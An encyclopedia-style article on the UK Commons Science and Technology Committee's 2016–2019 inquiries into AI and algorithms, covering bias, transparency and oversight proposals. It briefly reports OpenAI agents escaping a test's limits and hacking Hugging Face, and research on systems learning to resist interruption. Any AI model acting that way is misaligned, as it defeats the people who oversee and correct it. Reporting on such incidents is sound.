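# The Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiries into artificial intelligence and algorithms, 2016–2019

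## The committee and its two inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs from several parties, held two inquiries into artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2019. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the report of the first inquiry, recommended that the government set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to draw up principles for AI and advise ministers on it. *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), the report of the second, called for ways to ensure accountability for algorithmic decisions, which are decisions about people that software makes or strongly shapes.

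### What a select committee can do

A select committee examines one area of government on behalf of the House of Commons. It chooses its own subjects, invites written evidence from anyone, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report with recommendations. Standing Order 152, one of the permanent rules of the House, gives these committees the power to send for people, papers and records. They cannot order ministers to appear, because ministers are members of Parliament, but ministers attend by convention. The government must then answer each report in writing. It normally has two months, as the Science and Technology Committee noted in *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*, its web summary of the 2018 report.

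Ministers do not have to follow a committee's recommendations. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who became chair in autumn 2016, gave an example in a debate in February 2017 (Parallel Parliament, 2017). The committee had asked the government to explain how smart energy meters would benefit the country as a whole, as well as what they would save each household. The government dismissed the recommendation. The debate could not end in a vote on the subject, so Metcalfe could only ask the minister whether that was still the government's view. The government did publish the updated cost figures that the committee had wanted in the same report.

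The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee covers science and technology policy across all departments, whereas most select committees follow a single department. The only body it shadowed was the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Its broad remit let it take up AI, which touched health, policing, transport and employment. Between 2023 and 2026 it was the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and shadowed a department of the same name. The government closed that department in 2026, and the committee was to return to its old name and remit, as Research Agenda reported in *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). It now shares the subject of AI with the new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which in October 2026 announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance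 in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

### Algorithms, machine learning and training data

An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem or completing a task. For example, a programmer can write a simple spam filter by hand, with a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if it comes from an unknown sender and contains the word "lottery". Anyone who reads the rule can see why the filter moved a particular message.

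In machine learning, software derives rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, the programmer supplies training data, in this case thousands of messages that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail. The software searches them for the combination of words, senders and links that best separates the two groups, then applies that combination to new messages. In 2016 the committee described the result as a statistical rule that correlates inputs with the correct outputs, and listed spam filtering among the everyday uses of machine learning.

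A rule learned this way can only be as good as its examples. If the people who sorted the messages threw away every newsletter from one charity, the filter will probably do the same. This hardly matters with a nuisance email, but the same technique can sift job applications. Bias in algorithms often comes from earlier human bias in the data, as the Royal Statistical Society argued in *The use of algorithms in decision making*, its evidence to the second inquiry. The society also said that neural networks, a family of machine learning methods, can quickly become too complex for people to understand all their functions. It thought developers could explain many other algorithms readily enough if they were open to audit.

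In its 2018 report, the committee treated machine learning as a subset of AI but accepted that many people use the two terms interchangeably.

### The first inquiry, 2016–2017

The first inquiry grew out of an "evidence check" that the committee began under its Conservative chair, Nicola Blackwood. The committee asked the government to set out the evidence behind its policies in several areas. It put the answers online and invited experts and the public to comment by 29 January 2016, as Utility Week reported in *public invited to scrutinise smart meter policy*. One request concerned AI, but the government could not produce even a short statement of the evidence behind its policy. The committee gave this as its reason for examining the subject.

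Why the government failed is less certain. The committee later reviewed the exercise in a press notice, which WiredGov republished as *Government not clear on smart meter benefits* (2016). It had asked for statements in nine policy areas, and in two of them ministers supplied nothing because nobody could identify a lead department. The notice does not name the two, but AI was very probably one of them. If so, the government failed partly because no department regarded AI policy as its job. The committee's explanation for the weak answers across the nine areas was that at best some departments lacked experience in communicating their evidence, and at worst some policies had too little evidence behind them.

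The inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The MPs asked for views on four matters:

- the effect of robotics and AI on jobs and skills;
- whether the UK was making use of the social and economic opportunities;
- whether research funding would keep the country at the forefront;
- the social, legal and ethical issues.

The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses on 24 May and 28 June. It also visited the London offices of Google DeepMind, an AI company. The witnesses included university researchers, a Microsoft executive, a manager from the robot maker ABB, representatives of public research funders, and a campaigner concerned about autonomous weapons. No minister appeared, but the business department sent written evidence.

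A week before the inquiry opened, DeepMind's program AlphaGo completed a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Many researchers had seen Go as a grand challenge for AI. The committee called the result a watershed, but was just as struck by the program's limits. DeepMind conceded in its submission that AlphaGo could so far only play Go. The MPs described systems that handle a single kind of task as "narrow" AI. They contrasted these with "general" AI, which would be akin to human intelligence and had not yet been built. They also observed that translation software struggled with syntax and did not understand what it translated.

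The experts at the first hearing encouraged this view. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the computer scientist Nick Jennings told Blackwood that narrow AI was already routine, for example in smartphone voice recognition, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Stephen Muggleton, another computer scientist, was more concerned about communication. He pointed out that only the human player could explain what had happened after the Go match. The MPs also quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that it could be a terrible mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They took no side on when general AI might arrive, or whether it was possible at all, and concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation.

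By late 2026 developers were running general-purpose AI systems as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In September of that year Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI about an incident in which several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked how the government assessed the incident (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

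Blackwood left the chair on 19 July 2016, before the first inquiry was finished, when she was promoted to the government. Tania Mathias, also a Conservative, took over as interim chair. Five of the committee's members, four Conservatives and one from the Scottish National Party, met on 13 September and agreed the text of the report, which the committee published on 12 October. In the press notice, which WiredGov republished as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Mathias complained that government leadership in the field had been lacking. She welcomed the Partnership on AI, which Google, Amazon and other companies had just formed, but said that it did not absolve the government of its responsibilities.

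The government replied on 16 January 2017, about five weeks after the usual two-month deadline. By then Metcalfe chaired the committee.

### The second inquiry, 2017–2019

The idea for the second inquiry came from outside Parliament. Through a scheme called "My Science Inquiry", the committee invited the public to propose subjects to investigate and received more than 70 ideas. Nine people presented theirs to the MPs in person at the start of February 2017, as PublicTechnology reported in *MPs to investigate the use of algorithms in decision-making*. One was Stephanie Mathisen, campaigns and policy officer at Sense about Science, which campaigns on the public use of evidence.

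Mathisen argued that algorithms had taken over decisions from people quickly and with little debate, in matters as different as sifting job applications and releasing prisoners on bail. They might remove unconscious bias or copy existing discrimination and make it worse. She added that without transparency, the people affected could not challenge the outcome. Her words appear in the committee's announcement of the inquiry, which WiredGov republished as *Dragons' Den style pitches yield three new inquiries* (2017) on 28 February. Metcalfe presented the inquiry as a question of how best to use algorithms in decisions that affect people and what safeguards and oversight they need.

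The deadline for evidence was 21 April 2017. Three days earlier, the prime minister, Theresa May, had announced a general election for June. The committee received 47 submissions, including ones from Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, but the inquiry lapsed because of the election.

After the election, Norman Lamb, a Liberal Democrat, became chair of a largely new committee. Of its eleven members in May 2018, only Carol Monaghan and Graham Stringer had been members when the 2016 report appeared, though Metcalfe stayed on as an ordinary member. The new MPs decided to continue the work and keep the earlier evidence, as Nikolova (2017) reported in *UK Parliamentary Committee asks about algorithm use in decision-making*. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry* lists 13 September 2017 as the opening date, but Metcalfe had launched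 the inquiry more than six months earlier.

The terms of the reopened inquiry, which the computer scientist Tom Crick (2017) reproduced in *Commons Select Committee inquiry*, stayed close to Mathisen's pitch. The MPs asked how widely public bodies and businesses used algorithms to make decisions, and whether anyone could identify good practice in detecting bias and in making decisions that people could understand and challenge. They also asked how regulators might oversee such decisions, naming the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in particular.

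The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people, gives those people rights over it, and contains some rules on automated decisions. It applied in the UK from 25 May 2018, and the UK kept it, with changes, after leaving the EU. While the committee was finishing its report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforced data protection law in the UK, was investigating Cambridge Analytica. This political consultancy had used data about Facebook users to help target campaign messages. The committee called the affair a test case for the regulation of data.

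This inquiry was larger than the first. Another 31 submissions brought the total to 78, and the MPs questioned 21 witnesses over four days between 14 November 2017 and 23 January 2018, after a private introductory seminar in October. Jennings returned, now representing the Royal Academy of Engineering. Staff also came from Google, Microsoft, Twitter, the credit reference company Experian and Durham Constabulary, a police force that used an algorithm to help assess whether suspects could be eligible for a deferred prosecution. The witnesses on the last day were the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, and the minister for digital, Margot James, so this time the MPs could question the government in person.

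The committee published the report on 23 May 2018, two days before the GDPR took effect. Many of the report's recommendations were for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government had announced the previous November. The government replied on 10 September 2018, about seven weeks late. UK Parliament lists no later publication from the inquiry, which formally closed on 9 September 2019.

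## The proposal for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted a permanent body because it expected AI to raise the same ethical and legal problems in one field after another. Its 2016 report covered opaque decisions, bias, privacy, liability, autonomous weapons and the difficulty of checking systems that keep learning.

### The problems behind the proposal

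Engineers can check some safety-critical software before anyone uses it. At the first hearing, Nick Jennings told the Committee that developers who invest in the right tools can prove that a fixed program will do certain things and not others. A system that keeps learning after its release is harder to check, because its behaviour changes and an earlier proof may no longer hold. Jennings said that researchers did not really know how to check such systems in general. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, partly blamed his own field, where researchers had concentrated on slightly better performance at tasks such as classifying images and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as a secondary goal.

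Some researchers had begun to work on safety, and the committee noted two projects from June 2016. In one, Google DeepMind and academics at Oxford were developing what the press called a "kill switch". If being stopped lowers its score, a system that learns by trial and error to maximise that score may learn to prevent the interruption. The researchers wanted people to be able to interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The other project was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of the problems it covered was "safe exploration", or how a system can try new actions without doing serious damage.

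Safe exploration also came up on 6 June, when Nicola Blackwood and two other MPs visited DeepMind and questioned its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company said it was talking to other AI developers about standards and best practice. The MPs listed safety among the issues that needed monitoring but made no recommendation about safety research.

The committee's example of an opaque decision was a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which was so unusual that commentators assumed the program had malfunctioned. AlphaGo won the game, and nobody could fully explain the move. The committee thought the lack of an explanation did not matter in a board game but would matter in medicine or finance. Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, had suggested that patients might not accept an algorithm's decision about their treatment without a clear justification from a person.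 Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted investigators to be able to inspect the logic behind any decision that turned out disastrously wrong.

As an example of bias, the report cited Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Dave Coplin of Microsoft told the MPs that every algorithm contains the biases of the people who wrote it. Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada of the University of Nottingham pointed instead to the choice of training data. This explanation fits the photo app better, because software trained mainly on white faces will recognise other faces less well.

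The privacy case was DeepMind's work with NHS hospitals. Newspapers had asked how much patient data the company could see and whether patients had consented. One project was an app to help doctors detect acute kidney injury, but according to the committee's note of its visit, the app did not use AI, so the dispute was partly about medical records in general. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that AI can extract more information from the same data, so people lose more privacy even if they share no more than before.

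Liability came up mainly over driverless cars. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, gave the example of a car that causes one kind of harm to avoid another, where responsibility might lie with the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner. It said that if Parliament left the question to the courts, the law would develop only after accidents, which would be very expensive and stressful for the people involved. In July 2016 ministers proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to drivers who had handed full control to the car, and letting the courts decide who was at fault under existing law.

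Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons that cause unnecessary harm, told the MPs that he wanted a human to specify every target. He also said that soldiers might not be comfortable answering for a system they did not fully understand. The government said that humans would always control British weapons and that international humanitarian law was sufficient. Article 36 replied that officials should explain what form this control would take. The committee set out both views without choosing between them, and left weapons out of its closing list of issues to monitor.

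### The models that witnesses proposed

The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which both study threats to humanity's survival, wanted a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired a government inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the early 1980s, and Parliament later created a regulator for fertility treatment and embryo research. Jennings made the strongest argument for this model. He thought the inquiry and the regulator had worked well, but that nobody had engaged the public early enough about genetically modified plants. On this view, a country should discuss a disturbing technology before opinions become fixed, and then write its rules.

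Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, proposed a permanent Machine Intelligence Commission with powers similar to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised governments from 1970 to 2011. The Royal Commission could call for witnesses and documents, but it could not make rules. Mulgan complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The committee found some support for this view. DeepMind had an ethics board, an engineers' institute had begun an initiative on ethical design, and the European Parliament was examining the law on robots, but it was unclear whether they were learning from each other. A permanent commission could also return to a subject as the technology changed, which an inquiry like Warnock's could not.

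Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, said people are comfortable about flying because an authority regulates it and investigators examine every accident properly. He expected that AI would probably need something similar as it developed, for instance to check autonomous vehicles. Such a regulator would do the most to protect the public, because it could refuse permission to operate, as the Civil Aviation Authority can. But in 2016 an AI regulator would have had few reliable tests to apply. Aviation regulators know fairly well what a safe aircraft is, while Nelson called the opacity of learning systems a fundamental scientific problem.

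Some witnesses made a similar case against early regulation. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, asked the government to let developers test the technology openly and to regulate once it had "more information about what the issues are". He said that too much red tape at the wrong time would stop people from finding out what those issues were. The trade association techUK warned that early rules could stifle innovation and make the UK lose its lead. Both still wanted some oversight of AI. techUK called a framework for discussing the legal and ethical questions "vital", and Buckingham wanted standards for checking systems. Other witnesses from industry were more impatient. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB said that standards and law were failing to keep up with robotics, and that people needed a clear picture of where they were heading.

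| Model | Main supporters | Powers | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock-style commission | Oxford and Cambridge institutes | Investigates and recommends | Ends when it has reported |
| Machine Intelligence Commission | Nesta | Investigates, with power to call for evidence | Standing |
| Aviation-style regulator | Philip Nelson, as a probable future need | Sets and enforces rules | Standing, under an Act of Parliament |
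| Testing before regulation | techUK, Rob Buckingham | Existing law only | Until the problems are clearer |
| The committee's Commission on AI | The MPs | Draws up principles and advises ministers | Standing, with no Act of Parliament requested |

### What the committee recommended

The MPs agreed that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but thought it vital to start scrutinising AI's ethical, legal and social effects at once. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute. It would examine the implications of recent and potential developments, establish principles for developing and applying AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress. It would also coordinate closely with the Council of Data Ethics, which the committee had proposed earlier in the year and believed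 the government was setting up.

The commission's members would include lawyers, social scientists and philosophers as well as computer scientists, natural scientists, mathematicians and engineers. The committee also wanted people from industry, charities and the general public, together with a wide programme of public dialogue. Its evidence suggested that existing efforts were too narrow. In March 2016 Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science policy, had held a workshop on robotics and autonomous systems (RAS) called "RAS Policy and the Public". According to its website, it invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders. Hereward College, which teaches disabled young people, described a "massive disconnect" between the robots that universities built and what people needed at home.

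The proposal was closest to Nesta's, but weaker. The committee did not ask for powers to obtain documents or question companies, and said nothing about a budget or who would appoint the members. It also did not ask for an Act of Parliament to fix the Commission's duties and make it harder to abolish. A Commission on these terms could have started quickly, without waiting for legislation, but it would have depended on the continued goodwill of ministers and its host institute. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution was also set up without an Act, and ministers had closed it after four decades.

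### The replies

Within days, on 21 October 2016, the Turing Institute's chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, wrote to Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair. He said the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission" if the proposal went ahead, Tech Monitor reported. Metcalfe was pleased that the institute was "ready to lead" the Commission. The offer depended on a decision that the government had not made, though Tech Monitor called the exchange a big step towards an AI ethics board.

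The wider response was friendly but less specific. In *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016), the association techUK welcomed the report as a step in the right direction. The Royal Society (2016), the UK's national academy of sciences, responded on publication day by pointing to a rapid review it was already carrying out with the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences. The review was examining how the UK should govern data and machine learning.

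In January 2017 ministers replied that the two academies were already reviewing the matter, according to the committee's 2018 account on the UK Parliament website. They set up no Commission. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since the academies were about to recommend how the UK should govern these technologies, and a new body might have duplicated or pre-empted their advice. But the committee had asked for continuous monitoring, which a rapid review could not provide. The review's report, published in June 2017, set out principles for governing data but, as the committee later complained, did not deal with algorithms more generally.

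The reply also fitted the government's earlier evidence to the inquiry. Officials had first written that the academies, the Turing Institute, the Information Commissioner and other experts were discussing the effects of AI, without mentioning a role for the government. When the committee asked about this, they said that the government had a role in managing the risks and would keep working with such bodies. The leaders of the academies' project welcomed the government's signal in its January response that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation (Royal Society (2017)).

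### Skills and robotics

The committee's other demands concerned the economy, on which it had heard conflicting forecasts about jobs. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2014, in work published by the consultancy Deloitte, that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. The Bank of England had estimated that up to 15 million were at risk. Deloitte itself was more optimistic, because UK employment had more than doubled over a century and a half of technological change. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the 35% estimate, as Deloitte partner Angus Knowles-Cutler explained, covered only what machines would be technically able to do. It left out cost, practical difficulty and political resistance, so it did not predict how many people would lose their jobs. He also warned that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable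 than those paying £100,000 or more.

Since witnesses on both sides wanted better training, the MPs asked the government to publish its Digital Strategy, with plans for digital skills, "without delay". It had been due in January 2016, and in April ministers had promised to publish it that year. They published it in March 2017.

The committee also wanted a leadership council for robotics and autonomous systems. *RAS 2020*, a 2014 strategy by a group of academics and industrialists, had proposed one, and the science minister, Greg Clark, had promised in March 2015 to set it up. Buckingham, who co-wrote the strategy, told the MPs that it "did not happen" after a change of government. When asked why, the government said that things had moved on, and that it now had a lead official for robotics and meetings of senior officials across departments. The committee repeated the demand and added that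 the council should help to produce a national strategy, backed by the government and including a national robotics institute. Manufacturers had installed about 2,400 robots in the UK in 2015, compared with 75,000 in China.

The government committed to none of these in January 2017. It would "consider the best model of leadership" while it developed its industrial strategy, and review whether robotics needed a new centre, stronger existing centres or more grants, according to Out-Law News' *New UK centre on robotics being considered* (2017). But the prime minister, Theresa May, had announced an extra £2 billion a year for research and development by the end of the parliament, and a new challenge fund that would support technologies such as robotics and AI. She had also acknowledged the committee's case for a government strategy in a letter of November 2016, published as 10 Downing Street's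 *Robotics automation and artificial intelligence pm response* (2016).

### The Council of Data Ethics

The committee had designed its Commission to work alongside a Council of Data Ethics, which did not yet exist. It had recommended creating the council at the Turing Institute in its February 2016 report on big data, to address the balance between privacy, anonymity, security and public benefit. The government's reply, printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016), accepted the case for independent oversight but committed only to "consider how a Council for Data Science Ethics should be established". It described the Turing Institute as well placed to play a leading role.

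Others took this as a firm promise. Robertson (2016), in *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data*, reported that the government would set up the council. On 5 May Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who later chaired the committee, asked what the council would advise on and how ministers would find members with the right expertise. The minister, Matthew Hancock, referred her to the April reply, as UKPOL's *Chi Onwurah* (2016) records. By October the committee wrote that the government was "currently setting up" the council.

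The council seems never to have met. On 17 January 2017, the day after the government's response on AI, the Turing Institute named the members of its own Data Ethics Group. Floridi (2017), in *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group*, described it as a group of academics, not as the promised national council. Three months later, the Royal Statistical Society told the committee in *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017) that a national, independent council "would be helpful". The society had originally proposed the council to the big data inquiry, so it would probably have known if the council existed.

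By July 2017 the discussion had shifted to a "data ethics commission", and peers in the House of Lords were asking for a timetable. Lord Ashton of Hyde, speaking for the government, pointed to plans by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, for an independent convention on data ethics (Hansard (2017)). Ministers later said they were considering the academies' report and would announce the next steps shortly, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. In May 2018 the new committee noted that its predecessor had first called for an oversight body more than two years earlier.

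## Making algorithmic decisions open to challenge

Government departments, police forces and companies kept using algorithms to make decisions about people while ministers considered what kind of oversight body to create. In its 2018 report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined how such decisions go wrong and how the people affected could find out and object.

### How algorithms go wrong

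The committee thought that unsuitable training data was perhaps the biggest source of unfair bias. Louise Amoore of Durham University told the MPs about a black researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who found that the most widely used face recognition algorithms did not recognise her face, because developers had trained them mainly on white faces. Recruitment software has a similar weakness if a company trains it on past appointments. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society compared this to showing the software the company's best current staff and asking "can you get me more of those?"

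Too little data can also cause unfair decisions. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute explained that a bank trains its algorithm to find people who will probably repay a loan. If the bank has lent to few people of an applicant's ethnic background in their area, the algorithm cannot predict with enough certainty whether the applicant will repay, and the bank may turn away someone who would have. The bank is unlikely to discover the mistake, because it never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

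Under the heading "correlation without causation", the committee described an algorithm that courts used in Broward County, Florida. One of its questions was whether either of the defendant's parents had ever gone to jail or prison. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications objected that a defendant does not deserve a harsher sentence because of his father's record, even if the answer helps to predict reoffending. The heading does not fit this example very well, because the objection is about what a court should be allowed to consider, however reliable the correlation is. Google Flu Trends, which the committee mentioned elsewhere, is a better example of a misleading correlation. It predicted flu outbreaks from internet searches and at first closely matched official US figures. It reportedly became less accurate when media coverage led people who were not ill to search for flu, a kind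 of error that better statistics can correct.

Deleting the objectionable information may not help either. Amoore said that American developers had removed race from the data for algorithms used in criminal cases, but the algorithms had learned substitutes for it from postcodes and past patterns of crime. Durham Constabulary had a related problem with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which estimates the risk that a suspect will reoffend. The developers trained HART on more than 100,000 custody events from a five-year period, using 34 predictors. After a review, they removed a postcode field amid concerns that it discriminated against people from poorer areas. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that HART also relied on an Experian product that classified people by postcode, family composition and occupation.

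Durham asked critics to compare HART with the decisions officers would make without it, instead of with "some hypothetical perfection", and was running such a comparison. The comparison was a reasonable test of accuracy, but it did not address Amoore's other objection, that a lawyer cannot question a machine learning algorithm in the way they can question a witness about a judgement.

The last source of bias the committee listed was a lack of diversity in development teams. Weller and techUK both wanted more diversity among developers, but the committee gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong for lack of it. The face recognition failure may be one, since a more diverse team would probably have noticed it sooner.

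Some algorithmic failures involve neither bias nor machine learning. The NHS breast screening programme used an algorithm to invite women, and in May 2018 the health secretary said that a "coding error" had caused it to miss women aged between 68 and 71.

### A public list and a responsible minister

The committee asked the government to publish and maintain a list of the algorithms with significant impacts in central government, including planned projects. It thought the list would make departments more open and help businesses find work with the government. The tax authority, HMRC, aimed to automate 10 million processes by the end of 2018, but the government's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry gave little detail about how departments used AI to deliver services. The committee also wanted a "ministerial champion" to oversee high-impact algorithms across the public sector. Officials had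 told the MPs that no single department oversaw public sector algorithms as a whole.

A list also has drawbacks. Officials have to decide which impacts are significant and keep the entries current. A detailed entry on fraud detection could help people evade it, and Nick Jennings warned the MPs that people who know how a learning system works can try to trick it. But that risk is mainly a reason to leave out sensitive details, because a tool's name and purpose alone would rarely help anyone cheat.

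In September 2018 the government neither accepted nor rejected the proposed list of algorithms, UKAuthority reported in *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list*. It cited its new Data Ethics Framework, which encouraged public servants to be open about their tools and data "where possible", and said it would set out plans for transparency in a National Data Strategy. It did not address the proposal for a ministerial champion, Civil Service World reported in *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*. When a parliamentarian later asked who was responsible for overseeing algorithms in public services, the Cabinet Office again listed guidance and named no minister, according to Parallel Parliament.

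The government eventually introduced something close to the list, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). This is a standard form on which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It has been in place since the beginning of 2022, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Its use was voluntary at first. In January 2023 the legal charity Public Law Project told the committee's successors that the standard would have limited value unless it became compulsory and more detailed (*Governance of AI*, 2023).

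The charity was right about compulsion. In February 2024 the government announced that all central government departments would have to use the standard, and in December it published rules on which organisations and tools this covered. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, so about two years of voluntary use had produced roughly six. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, reported 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated unofficial count, found 136 records from 73 public bodies.

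These figures do not show how many tools are missing. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools they had identified by March of that year and excluded their arm's length bodies, to which the government is extending the requirement in phases. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part, so a police force with a tool like HART need not publish a record. The standard covers tools in use, whereas the committee had wanted the list to include planned projects too.

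Critics want more than a fuller register. In *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*, Ariane Adam of Public Law Project said it remained "obscure and unclear" which systems public bodies used and whether those systems worked lawfully and fairly. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) argued in *The Inscrutable Code* that automated government systems receive too little public scrutiny both before and after officials start using them.

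The ministerial side has changed less. When asked in February 2026 whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, pointed to the ATRS, as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) shows. His brief was close to the role the committee had proposed, but he described a publication scheme run by the Government Digital Service. The committee had wanted a minister who would also coordinate how departments developed algorithms and dealt with private suppliers.

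### Disclosure or explanation

Publishing the existence of an algorithm does not reveal how it works. Some witnesses wanted public bodies to disclose the code itself. France already required this for algorithms its government developed, and New York's city council had considered a similar rule before setting up a task force instead. The committee suggested that if the breast screening error was as simple as it seemed, someone might have spotted it much sooner in published code.

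This argument is weaker for machine learning. Janet Bastiman, who gave written evidence, doubted that ordinary users could understand or challenge a result even if they had the model's full structure, weightings and training data. University College London warned that outsiders might be able to recover personal data from a published model. Companies also had trade secrets to protect. Jennings's warning about trickery had a precedent in web search, where spammers paid each other for links to rank higher after Google published its original method for ranking pages.

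Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed getting around these problems with "counterfactual explanations", in which an organisation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. A bank might tell a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £15,000 higher. This gives the applicant useful information without requiring the bank to open the "black box". But a true statement about income would not reveal whether the applicant's postcode had also lowered their score. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore needs more information than the applicant does, including access to the data. The Royal Statistical Society had made a similar point in its 2017 evidence, saying that people might be unable to reproduce or contest a decision if they knew the type of algorithm but could not see its training data.

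The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted explanation and "as much transparency as possible" where an algorithm could seriously harm people or their rights. It said the government should, by default, publish explanations of algorithms that affected rights and liberties, and that these should be good enough for a reasonable person to challenge a decision. It also wanted organisations to publish at least summaries of their data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR required before high-risk uses of personal data. Denham, the Information Commissioner, had told the committee that she would not promote publication, because of commercial sensitivities.

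In September 2018 the government said only that it was "considering how it can best support transparency". By 2026 it had in practice chosen to explain its algorithmic tools. A record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) describes a tool and its purpose in general terms, but does not tell people why the tool produced a particular result for them. In March 2026 officials evaluated how far the records improved public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

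The committee hoped that "data trusts", agreed frameworks for sharing data safely and fairly, would let companies release confidential material in a protected form. It also saw them as a way to negotiate better terms for public data. In 2015 the Royal Free NHS trust had given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records and received no money in return. Shah thought the NHS had undervalued its data because it was "seduced by the magic of the algorithm company". The MPs wanted the Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing body, to commission a review of how to buy algorithms from private partners. The government replied that the service would "explore the points raised" and that data trusts could be one way to support such deals. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called the whole response "overwhelmingly positive",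 while The Register's *MPs' proposal to cash in on public-private algos given a solid 'maybe'* (2018) noted that the government had made no firm commitment on buying algorithms. The government had been clearer about the NHS the week before, when it announced plans to ensure that private firms "fairly rewarded" the health service for its data. Data trusts developed slowly, and a later set of recommendations published by UK Parliament still urged the government to develop and deploy them.

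### A legal right to challenge

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people had the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions were decisions that were needed for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Denham's office, the ICO, called this "a powerful right". But Wachter told the MPs that nobody yet knew what counted as a significant effect. The article also did not mention a right to an explanation, which appeared only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps people interpret the law but is not legally binding.

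The committee worried most about the word "solely" in Article 22. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications warned that an algorithm might only advise in principle, while in practice staff would "just rubber-stamp" its advice. Article 22 would then not cover the decision, even though the algorithm had effectively made it. A European advisory group on data protection had tried to close this gap by saying that human involvement counted only if the person had the authority and competence to change decisions and regularly did so. The MPs still saw a "grey area" that might leave people unprotected. They also regretted that a new duty to notify people of automated decisions, now in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, covered only decisions that the law required or authorised.

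The committee described the right to explanation as a key part of accountability, but its recommendation was cautious. It asked the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the ICO to consider whether people should be able to challenge all significant algorithmic decisions and seek redress. Its press notice gave mortgages and loans as examples of such decisions (Wired-Gov, *Committee sets the agenda for new algorithmic ethics agency*, 2018).

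The Royal Statistical Society wanted the UK to develop the right to explanation, but thought Parliament could not set general standards of transparency because algorithms and their uses varied so much. In 2021 a group of Conservative MPs, asked by the prime minister to find regulations to cut, recommended abolishing Article 22. The Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review* objected that this would make individuals, rather than organisations, responsible for watching for unfair decisions. The objection is persuasive because the people affected usually know least about how an organisation reached its decision.

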